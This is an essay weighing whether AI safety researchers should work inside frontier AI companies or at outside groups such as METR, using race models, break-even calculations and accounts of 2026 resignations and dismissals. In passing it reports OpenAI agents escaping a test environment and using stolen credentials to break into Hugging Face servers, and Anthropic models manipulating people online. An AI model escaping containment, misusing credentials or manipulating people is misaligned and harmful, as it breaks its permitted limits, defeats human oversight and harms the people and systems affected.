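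Some applicants plan to do safety research and refuse any other work. Rogero thinks they misunderstand the problem, because most safety work at these companies helps the companies keep building or gives them an excuse to. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It gave developers more control over their models and was also a breakthrough in making chatbots that people would pay for. Developers can use tests of dangerous abilities as targets for improving a product, and research on what happens inside a model may show them how to build a more efficient one. If a researcher discovers something important for safety, a contract may stop them from sharing it outside the company.

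Rogero also answers the defence that someone else would take the job anyway. It holds only if the person speeds up development no more than their replacement would, improves safety more, and has no better option elsewhere. Rogero allows that the first condition may be true, though he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. He doubts the second. He rejects the third because policy work badly needs technical people and groups such as METR and Redwood Research are hiring.

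His example of human feedback is a good one, because it was the three leading companies' largest area of published safety research in the 2024 count and also among the most useful commercially. But his argument is much weaker against research with little commercial use, such as building models that misbehave to study them. An applicant can find out which kind of research a team does.

One commenter asked how anyone would align the companies' models if the companies had no alignment researchers. Rogero replied that he was advising the next applicant, not proposing to abolish the teams, and that a company's other researchers could use methods published by outsiders. He added that commercial pressure would keep Anthropic from delaying the training of its next model for long, even if its own alignment researchers recommended a delay. Anthropic has since postponed its main training run by about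 two months, so some delay is possible despite that pressure, but whether a long one is possible remains unknown.

### The break-even calculation

Another commenter called Rogero's attitude selective fatalism. This commenter argued that if a company has even a 20% chance of building aligned superintelligence, a newcomer could raise that chance, and that raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person.

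A third commenter asked what harm might accompany the gain of 0.01 percentage points. The commenter supposed that nonprofits would have an 80% chance of solving alignment if they had enough time. If the newcomer's work also sped up the company, the nonprofits would have less time and a lower chance of success. The commenter calculated that a drop of 0.0025 points would cancel the benefit.

The figure comes from the formula for two independent attempts, in which raising the company's chance helps only when the nonprofits fail, and lowering the nonprofits' chance hurts only when the company fails:

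gain = 0.01 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.002 percentage points

loss = 0.0025 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.002 percentage points

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the 80%. With the company's chance still at 20%, the break-even loss changes like this:

| Nonprofits' chance of success | Loss that cancels a gain of 0.01 points |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0006 |
| 80% | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.0063 |
| 20% | 0.0100 |
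| 5% | 0.0119 |

The company's 20% matters much less. Lowering it to 2% only reduces the break-even loss from 0.0025 to 0.0020, although one more researcher may not be able to add 0.01 points at a company with such poor prospects.

The 80% is generous because it assumes that the nonprofits get enough time and that the companies use their solution. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 25% chance they get the time and a 50% chance the companies then adopt what they find. Their overall chance is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10%. To cancel the same gain, the newcomer would have to reduce the chance of enough time by 0.028 percentage points, compared with 0.003 points in the commenter's version, where time and adoption were certain. People who expect the companies to race ahead whatever happens therefore have less reason to worry about speeding them up slightly, because the nonprofits were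 unlikely to finish anyway.

The two attempts are also unlikely to be independent, so the gain may not be 0.002 points. It would be zero if the newcomer's extra 0.01 points all came in cases where the nonprofits would have succeeded too, and the full 0.01 if they all came in cases where the nonprofits would have failed. A newcomer who pursues an approach that outsiders can't try, perhaps because it needs a company's computing power, is closer to the second case.

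The commenters' underlying disagreement was about who is likely to solve alignment. The critic of the companies thought they were only pretending to work on it, and that high salaries gave their staff a reason to believe ordinary machine-learning methods would succeed. The defender thought only those methods had a chance, and replied that people could just as easily accuse nonprofit researchers of choosing a pleasant job. Both accusations may be fair, but neither shows which methods work.

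### What one researcher does to the pace

The defender also replied that the good a safety researcher would do at a company would far outweigh the harm from any speed-up, and that only unrealistic probabilities could change this conclusion. Neither side estimated how large the speed-up would be.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), presents a model that allows a rough estimate. It covers three companies as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and uses them as illustrations, not forecasts.

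Each company in the model spends half of its computing power on making AI more capable. Suppose a safety researcher's methods happen to make that half go 0.01% further at one company (an invented figure). By Gan's formulas, the company finishes 0.00056 months sooner, which is about 25 minutes. If all three companies saved a month, the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) would rise by 0.083, and one company accounts for a third of that. Since there is only a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first place, the chance of catastrophe rises by

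0.00056 × 0.083 × ⅓ × 0.25 ≈ 0.000004

or 0.0004 percentage points. The safety work in the commenter's example gained 0.002 points, about five times as much.

By contrast, someone hired to make models more capable would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 0.04 points if they made the same computing power go 1% further. That is twenty times what the safety researcher gained. Rogero's argument is therefore much stronger against this kind of job, even if the person taking it cares about safety.

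The estimate for the safety researcher could still be too low, because most of the harm may come from rare discoveries. A one in 1,000 chance of finding a method that makes capability research 10% more effective would add as much expected harm as the routine 0.01%. Such discoveries do seem to happen, as with training on human feedback. But the defender is probably right about the typical safety job, if the researcher really could improve the company's odds by about 0.01 points.

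One person can't slow a company down much by leaving, either. In Gan's model, if all three companies halved the share of computing power they spend on capability research, the period would lengthen only from 18 to 22.1 months. The increase is small because their total computing power keeps growing, so a company that slows down has more of it when it reaches each later stage.

### How competing teams choose their precautions

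These estimates leave out how competitors react. Two people from the disputes over MIRI and FHI, Shulman and Bostrom, helped to produce the best-known model of that. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The model has these steps:

1. Each team has an ability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ.
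2. Each team chooses its precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The AI is safe with probability s, where s is the winner's choice. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a competitor's safe AI as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks.

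Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se to it, because it gets s instead of s(1 − e). But it also adds a risk of ε to the wins it would have had anyway, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

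se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

or complete precautions if that comes to more than 1. Nobody can then do better by changing their own choice alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. More teams and more enmity both reduce precautions.

If each team knows only its own ability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they can't win otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the strongest team always wins. When it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses a level of precautions s = Δ/e, up to 1.

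The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that the full range of ability counts twice as much as the full range of precautions:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

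Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row, but the same change can lower it when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Knowing how competitors are progressing increases the danger because a team that learns it is behind has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a close competitor cuts its own precautions. This is also a problem for independent evaluators. METR informed the public by estimating that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic's competitors also learned from the estimate that they might be falling behind.

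However, companies that want to agree on limits need to know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and their results assume that the teams have no agreement. Gan cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden abilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. So publishing what companies can do may be necessary when they are negotiating, even if it may be harmful when they are simply racing.

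The model also shows why founding a company differs from joining one. Going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 33% in the no-information case with e = 1 and μ = 2. The people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic added a competitor, while someone who joins Anthropic now does not. But every team in the model has the same preferences, so the model can't show whether a new team that cares more about safety would make up for the extra competition.

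Some later models have more pessimistic results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), companies race however terrible the catastrophe would be. Suppose being first is worth 10, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses 1,000, whoever goes first. A company that goes first can expect 10 − 100, or −90. If it lets a competitor go first, it can expect −100. Going first is better by 10, and still would be if the loss were a million. This holds only if the competitor is certain to go ahead and would be equally careful. If the company could persuade its competitor to wait too, it could expect 0, which is better than either.

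### What a common limit could add

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include time, so nobody in it can use extra time to learn how to make AI safer. Time matters a great deal in Gan's model. If a rule held all three companies to the same pace, set to suit their joint interests, they would take 69 months instead of 18 to get through the dangerous period, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. Raising the share of computing power each company uses for safety from 5% to 25%, without slowing the race, would only reduce the chance to 53.6%.

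A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its competitors slow down only partway. Voluntary audits don't slow the race either. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

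The large benefit of waiting depends on Gan's assumptions that safety knowledge builds up steadily and that half of the usual progress needs no dedicated computing power. If researchers learn mostly by studying each new generation of models, a slower pace would help less. If they learned nothing while waiting, delay could add risk, because people would spend longer living with dangerous systems. But the comparison suggests that a researcher might do more good by making a common limit slightly more likely than by improving a single company's methods.

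### Strengthening the most careful leader

In June 2026, the machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch drew the opposite conclusion from Rogero's, arguing that talent should go to the most careful of the leading companies because a company with a large lead can be cautious without being overtaken.

The race model supports part of this. Suppose everyone knows that the top two teams have abilities of 1.6 and 1.2, and e is 1. The leader can take precautions of 0.4 and still score 1.2, the most the second team could score with no precautions. New talent that adds 0.1 to the leader's ability raises its precautions to 0.5, but adding the same talent to the second team lowers the leader's precautions to 0.3. In this situation, spreading safety-minded people evenly among the companies would be a mistake.

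The leader in this example doesn't have to be especially careful, because all the teams want the same things. By this reasoning, people should join whichever company is ahead. That goes further than Kirsch does, and is a reason to be suspicious of the model. A real company could use its lead to earn more money or to extend it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also warns that a company can be the best alternative and still not be good enough.

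The model also holds abilities fixed, so making the leader stronger doesn't bring powerful AI any closer. In reality, recruits who widen the leader's lead may also shorten everyone's time. If they help the leader finish a month sooner and it spends an extra month on precautions, the leader is more careful but outsiders have no more time than before.

A lead also gives a company only limited time for caution. The common pace in Gan's model takes 51 months longer than the race. A company three months ahead (an invented figure) could wait three months and still be first, but that is only about 6% of the extra time, and its competitors would keep going in the meantime. Kirsch's argument is most convincing when a short delay would fix a known problem and the leader has already shown that it will accept a delay. Anthropic's postponed training run is some evidence that Anthropic will, though that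 delay is short.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and called on other employees to rethink their work (*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

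*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes posts in which Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", and that they believed they had to do it themselves because no one else would act responsibly. This is close to the reasoning in the model where the catastrophe cancels out. People can fully believe in the danger and still race if they are sure that someone worse would otherwise win.

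His inside knowledge of Anthropic was limited, since he had spent only four months of his three years at the two companies there. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that people under pressure to race would have to cut corners in future. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore mostly about the decision to race, which outsiders can judge as well as he can. He gave up Anthropic shares to make the charge, leaving two months before he would have received any, though he kept his OpenAI shares.

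The most useful reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him agreeing that AI could kill everyone and putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

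Both decisions can make sense. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. That work makes models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to the pace of AI development. If Hubinger left, the company would lose far more safety work than speed. A researcher with an offer from Anthropic's alignment team should give more weight to Hubinger's admission that there is no plan than to Coxon's departure. The admission could be a reason to join, because the work is unfinished, or to stay away, because the company keeps building anyway.

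Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon, according to Calcalist, thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wanted a slower pace with no halt to training. paddo objected that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing. The objection was reasonable in September, before Anthropic announced its delay.

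The publicity Coxon attracted may have affected the race more than the loss of his work did. His first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count, compared with about 6 million for Leike's criticism of OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for another Anthropic researcher's resignation in February 2026. Someone who plans to join a company and later resign publicly can't count on an audience like Coxon's.

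### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built tools for its researchers, and left after almost two years. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes in more detail how good intentions can intensify a race. If employees think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier to justify compromises on safety, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how reluctant Anthropic seemed to risk falling behind.

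According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. Zarkesh now believes that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting more pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese companies stronger models to copy through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

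The letter also says that Anthropic has a motive to distrust its competitors, because the better it thinks of them, the harder it is to justify its own speed as a safety measure. Employees have a similar personal motive, because people who took the job to help the world find it painful to consider that they may be making it worse. Zarkesh recognised the extent of this only after leaving.

In the race model's terms, Zarkesh describes a company with a reason to keep its enmity high. When five teams knew neither their own ability nor each other's, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 increased the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. So a belief that helps one person choose the best company can do harm when every company holds it about the others.

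Anthropic's defenders can reply that a belief may be convenient and still be true. OpenAI did break its promise to provide computing power for safety work, and a company that trusted every competitor would be easy to exploit. They can also doubt that Anthropic sped up the race much, since OpenAI and Google would have competed with each other anyway. Zarkesh doesn't estimate how much slower they would have gone without Anthropic, and nobody can measure it directly.

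Zarkesh gives Anthropic a lot of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, including moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. The letter asks the company to question its beliefs about its competitors, because any agreement to slow down will need trust. It doesn't ask Anthropic to close. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices, but Zarkesh thinks this will have little effect on companies that don't trust Anthropic.

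OpenAI had recently published how well its models predict text, the measure it proposed for setting limits. Companies normally guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh called the disclosure an olive branch, but acknowledged that OpenAI may also favour this measure because it would benefit from it. Any limit will suit some companies better than others, so Anthropic will always be able to find a reasonable objection. To find out whether Zarkesh is right, an applicant could ask Anthropic's staff which limit they would accept even if it meant losing the company's lead.

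## Working inside an AI company or outside it

Staff at a frontier AI company can experiment on unreleased models with a lot of computing power, get their methods into products, and argue with the people who make decisions. People outside the companies, such as those at nonprofits, can publish and criticise more freely, advise governments independently of AI developers, and do research that no company would pay for. The difference is smaller for the researcher choosing between METR and Anthropic's alignment team, since a METR team now has access like that of Anthropic's employees.

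### Models, computing power and information

If a dangerous tendency first appears in an unreleased model, only people with access to that model can study it before the company decides whether to sell it. 80,000 Hours also expects insiders to have more computing power, better tools for experiments, more information and stronger collaborators.

Anthropic's April experiment with automated researchers illustrates what this access adds. An outside group could have paid for the same experiment, but without access to the company's production training system, it would not have learned that the best method failed there.

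AI companies sometimes give outsiders access, even to investigate a serious failure. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). But OpenAI chose the investigator, and companies can limit what an evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence on the pace of its research.

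Working inside an AI company probably helps most with research that involves retraining a frontier model, which no company is likely to let an outside researcher do. It helps less with testing finished models and investigating accidents.

### From a result to a product

An insider with a promising method can take it to the people who train the next model, find out why it doesn't suit them, and change it. An outsider usually has to publish the method and hope somebody at a company has time to try it.

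80,000 Hours thinks the responsible scaling policy Anthropic adopted in 2023 influenced other AI companies. The policy committed Anthropic to strengthening its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies within about a year. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea from outside Anthropic. An outside group can therefore supply a good idea, although a competitor's example may do more to get other companies to adopt it.

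Companies can also drop rules they have adopted, as Anthropic did with the central promise of its policy, so someone who joins a company to improve its rules may have to stay to defend them.

### A voice in decisions

80,000 Hours advises people not to take a job mainly to influence a company's culture or decisions, though it counts such influence as a possible bonus. After the events of 2026, this advice looks too pessimistic for some employees. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers has gained extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other companies. These researchers have power because they are scarce. Competition for the most sought-after scientists had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation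 to keep them.

Some of the changes at OpenAI were substantial. Its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of its researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI had resisted regulation, but it recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent audit bill in California. Employees say they helped bring this about. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

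It is hard to tell how much credit the researchers deserve. OpenAI's spokesperson said debate inside the company is good, but its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and wanted to shape regulation because some of it seemed inevitable. The companies might have changed course without the researchers, though perhaps later. The cancelled donation is the clearest case because employees had objected to that group, but Brockman may have had other reasons.

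Safety-minded employees who gain influence over a company may also reduce its influence in Washington. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Even if the complaint is right, the result could still be good on balance if the company would otherwise have used its influence against regulation.

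A junior researcher is unlikely to have the leverage of a scientist whom every competitor wants to hire. Someone junior can still sign a letter, as more than 1,000 employees did with the petition for tools to slow AI development, or publicly support a colleague. Several people still at Anthropic endorsed the concerns Jacob Coxon expressed when he resigned. But one more signature on a list of 1,000 adds little, so a junior researcher needs a good reason for taking the job besides the hope of changing the company's direction.

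### Dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups describing the dismissals and their concerns about AI. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what the information was or what each dismissed person had done with it.

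ABC News reported some of the researchers' side. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator the company itself had brought in after the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

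Outsiders can't determine who is right without knowing what the three shared. A company has to protect its secrets, and people can break a reasonable rule with good motives. But Korbak's account matters to anyone considering METR as well as OpenAI, because an evaluator learns much of what it knows from a company's employees. If employees think they could lose their jobs over a badly judged conversation, they will tell the evaluator less, even if nobody intended that effect. The three researchers said they feared that the company's internal and external statements about them had already made people less willing to disagree openly.

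David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on October 3. He had led transparency work on its safety team and, by his own account, the writing of the safety reports for its major launches. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes his essay for *The Atlantic*, in which he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but said that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error".

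An OpenAI safety employee who resigned argued that a company that releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards will inevitably have occasional failures, and that these get bigger as AI becomes more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which carries extracts published by TechCrunch, reports that he cited the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

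Robinson's argument is sound if failures get worse with each generation of models. If, for illustration, the harm from a failure doubled each time, the company would have to halve the chance of failure with every new model to keep the expected harm constant, and it might not learn from past mistakes fast enough. A defender of OpenAI could reply that nobody can anticipate every problem in the laboratory, so small failures now may prevent larger ones later. That defence gets weaker as even the smallest failures become serious.

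Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, presents him as the latest of several tech workers to quit over AI safety. TechCrunch reported no link between his departure and the dismissals. The dismissals concern how much an employee can safely share, while Robinson's resignation suggests that someone can produce a company's safety reports for years and still conclude that it works in the wrong way. But people who think they are changing things from inside have less reason to write essays about it, so public accounts probably understate influence from inside.

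### Freedom to publish and criticise

A company might hold back research because publishing it would help competitors or criminals, embarrass the company, or hurt its sales. An employee often can't tell which of these reasons is behind a refusal.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also thought the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Windows Central later summarised a WIRED report in which anonymous sources close to OpenAI said the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects and preferred positive findings.

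Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind in 2025 and suggested how its leaders could better support security and privacy research. In *Career Update*, Willison attributes the move partly to Carlini's frustration with how hard it was to publish there after DeepMind merged with Google Brain. Carlini went to Anthropic, initially for a year, rather than to a nonprofit or university. So the choice between two companies can matter as much to a researcher as the choice between working inside or outside one.

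Contracts can also stop people from criticising a company after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it or reveal that they had signed. It ended the practice after a public outcry. Anthropic also used to have similar secret agreements and has said it won't enforce them.

That June, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They objected that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet covered by any law.

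In practice, some insiders now speak very freely. Curi describes largely freewheeling policies that let top researchers criticise competitors and discuss the AI race on X, and Evan Hubinger, while working for Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. An applicant should find out what a particular contract allows and whether people less senior than Hubinger speak as freely.

Outsiders also depend on other people. An evaluator may lose its access if it offends a company, or its income if it offends the field's largest funder. But outsiders have a clear advantage in work that would be useless or harmful to every company, such as MIRI's research on how governments could enforce a ban on superintelligence, because no company has a commercial reason to pay for it.

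### Credibility with governments

Politicians can't easily check what a company tells them about its own models, but they can compare it with an independent report. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, the congressman Greg Casar cited METR, which had listed as an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. He also asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had safeguards that guaranteed such an incident would not happen again. He noted that the company had not addressed this in its reply to his first letter, and he wanted full answers by September 15.

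This is good evidence that politicians use METR's findings, but only weak evidence that the findings change what companies do. A company doesn't have to answer a congressman's letter. METR also wouldn't have had much for him to cite if OpenAI had not let it investigate.

Independence matters most when a company says its models are safe. If a company warns that they are dangerous, people may find the warning more convincing because it goes against the company's interests. The people who built a model might therefore be best placed to persuade a government that it is too dangerous to release, if they are willing to say so.

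### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

At the end of October 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on whether AI might seek power, left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after almost seven years. He then joined Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and behaviour the company wants from its models. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of his reasons for the move and the reasons against it.

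He thought the job might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident of that. The work suits a philosopher, and Anthropic is one of the few places where someone can do it on a frontier model. He had also written about AI companies from a distance for years and wanted to see how his ideas about alignment would work in practice. He expected to learn a great deal even if he later decided to leave.

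Carlsmith took seriously the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. Anyone can write "do not take over the world", but nobody knows how to make sure a superhuman AI obeys. He replied that an AI could also do terrible harm while following its instructions, as in the story of King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch came true. He thought the many cases between clear obedience and clear disobedience might matter too, and that the constitution could affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

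Some of his critics think that frontier AI companies, including Anthropic, do more harm than good. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, because it can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying frightening behaviour in frontier models and sharing the evidence. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, because a fair comparison with a world without Anthropic has to include what its staff would be doing instead. But he didn't think this question settled whether to take a job there. A newcomer will by default strengthen whatever a company is already doing, but a particular person's work can still push in a good direction.

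He also granted that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI safety. That could make them think alike and leave the field badly exposed if the company goes wrong. He had no real answer to this and accepted that he would make the problem slightly worse.

He was much more critical of the industry than his choice of employer suggests. He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knew relied on good luck or on AI systems solving the problem themselves. He argued that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justification is that someone else would build it anyway.

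He therefore thinks a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He supports what he calls capability restraint, which means limiting or stopping frontier development, preferably worldwide and with enforcement. But he doesn't want everyone to work only on that, because a pause is useful mainly if people spend it learning how to make AI safe. He also thinks insiders can support restraint by giving credible evidence of danger and backing regulation. Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race by itself, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

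One commenter found it incredible that Carlsmith could write this and still take the job, and suggested he lobby for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith's position is consistent, since a person can think nobody should be building something and still want to make it safer while others build it. The commenter's point about alternatives was stronger. Carlsmith said much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain how he had compared his options, so readers can check his answers to the objections but not the comparison that might have changed his decision.

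### Karnofsky's case for a careful company

Holden Karnofsky, who criticized the Singularity Institute and later led Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic at the start of 2025 and defended the choice on the 80,000 Hours podcast that October. He thinks a safety-minded company that stays competitive can find out which precautions are practical and cheap enough to use in a real product, and that other companies can then adopt them. He doubts that the race is mainly a failure of coordination, because some developers would not want to slow down even if everyone else agreed to.

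80,000 Hours lists further things a responsible company could do. The company could use early AI systems, while they are still safe, to help with safety research and information security. It could also design tests for danger, warn others about its own models, lobby for good laws, or even merge with another developer to stop a dangerous release.

Most of these actions work better if the company is at the frontier, which is also a reason to help it succeed. A cheap precaution can spread through the industry because companies lose little by copying it, but an expensive one puts the careful company at a disadvantage. Carlsmith, who shares much of Karnofsky's reasoning, is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. The case is therefore good for safety methods that save money or cost little, and much weaker for a long delay.

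Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a stronger personal reason than most employees to think well of the company. Outsiders can still test his argument by checking whether other companies copy Anthropic's precautions once they know how burdensome those are.

### Benton and Engels leave for METR

Joe Benton, by contrast, left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 and planned to join METR. Hubinger had been his manager at Anthropic. Benton had meant to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation led him to do so sooner. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He mentions the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which Anthropic's models manipulated people online, and he thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic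 has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's.

Benton wants companies to stop accelerating, and thinks even holding progress at its current pace might be a win. He is optimistic about the technical tools for this, but thinks companies lack the political will and the legal protection, since those that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust claims. He doubts that political will can develop while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening, and points out that a company could lose control of its AI systems without the public ever knowing.

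He therefore wants to show that independent checks are possible. He also thinks the public should demand that companies disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, meet minimum safety standards, and let outsiders verify that they do.

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR at about the same time. He warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, as Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports.

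Benton and Carlsmith both think that AI could end or permanently disempower humanity, that competition makes it more dangerous, and that the world should restrain frontier development. They disagree more about what to work on. Benton thinks that outsiders lack the information they would need to demand restraint, and that he can help supply it. Carlsmith saw a shortage of careful thought about what a superhuman AI should be like, and Anthropic had offered him the chance to work on that question.

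The two decisions were also ten months apart. In that time Anthropic weakened its scaling policy, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had serious incidents with AI agents. An argument for joining in 2025 may be weaker in late 2026, especially if it relied on companies restraining themselves.

Benton's experience makes him more useful to METR, because somebody who has worked on a company's safety team knows which records to ask for and which reassuring answers to doubt. A researcher without that experience might reasonably work at Anthropic before joining METR, but this plan works only if they are still willing to leave.

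### Trying a job and leaving it

Carlsmith said he would leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake. Such an intention is worth a lot if the person carries it out. Suppose a company job is equally likely to do 10 units more good each year than the best outside job or 10 units less, and the person can find out which after one year. All these numbers are invented. If they stay for four years when the job is good and leave after one when it is bad, the expected gain is

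0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 15

If they would leave a bad job only with probability L, and otherwise stay for all four years, the gain becomes

0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × (10L + 40(1 − L)) = 15L

Someone who would certainly leave gains 15 units by trying the job, someone who would leave half the time gains 7.5, and someone who would never leave gains nothing, however much they learn about the job.

Pay makes L smaller. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier companies pay so well, and often reward people so much for staying longer, that some employees don't leave as soon as they think they should. It calls this problem "golden handcuffs". Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

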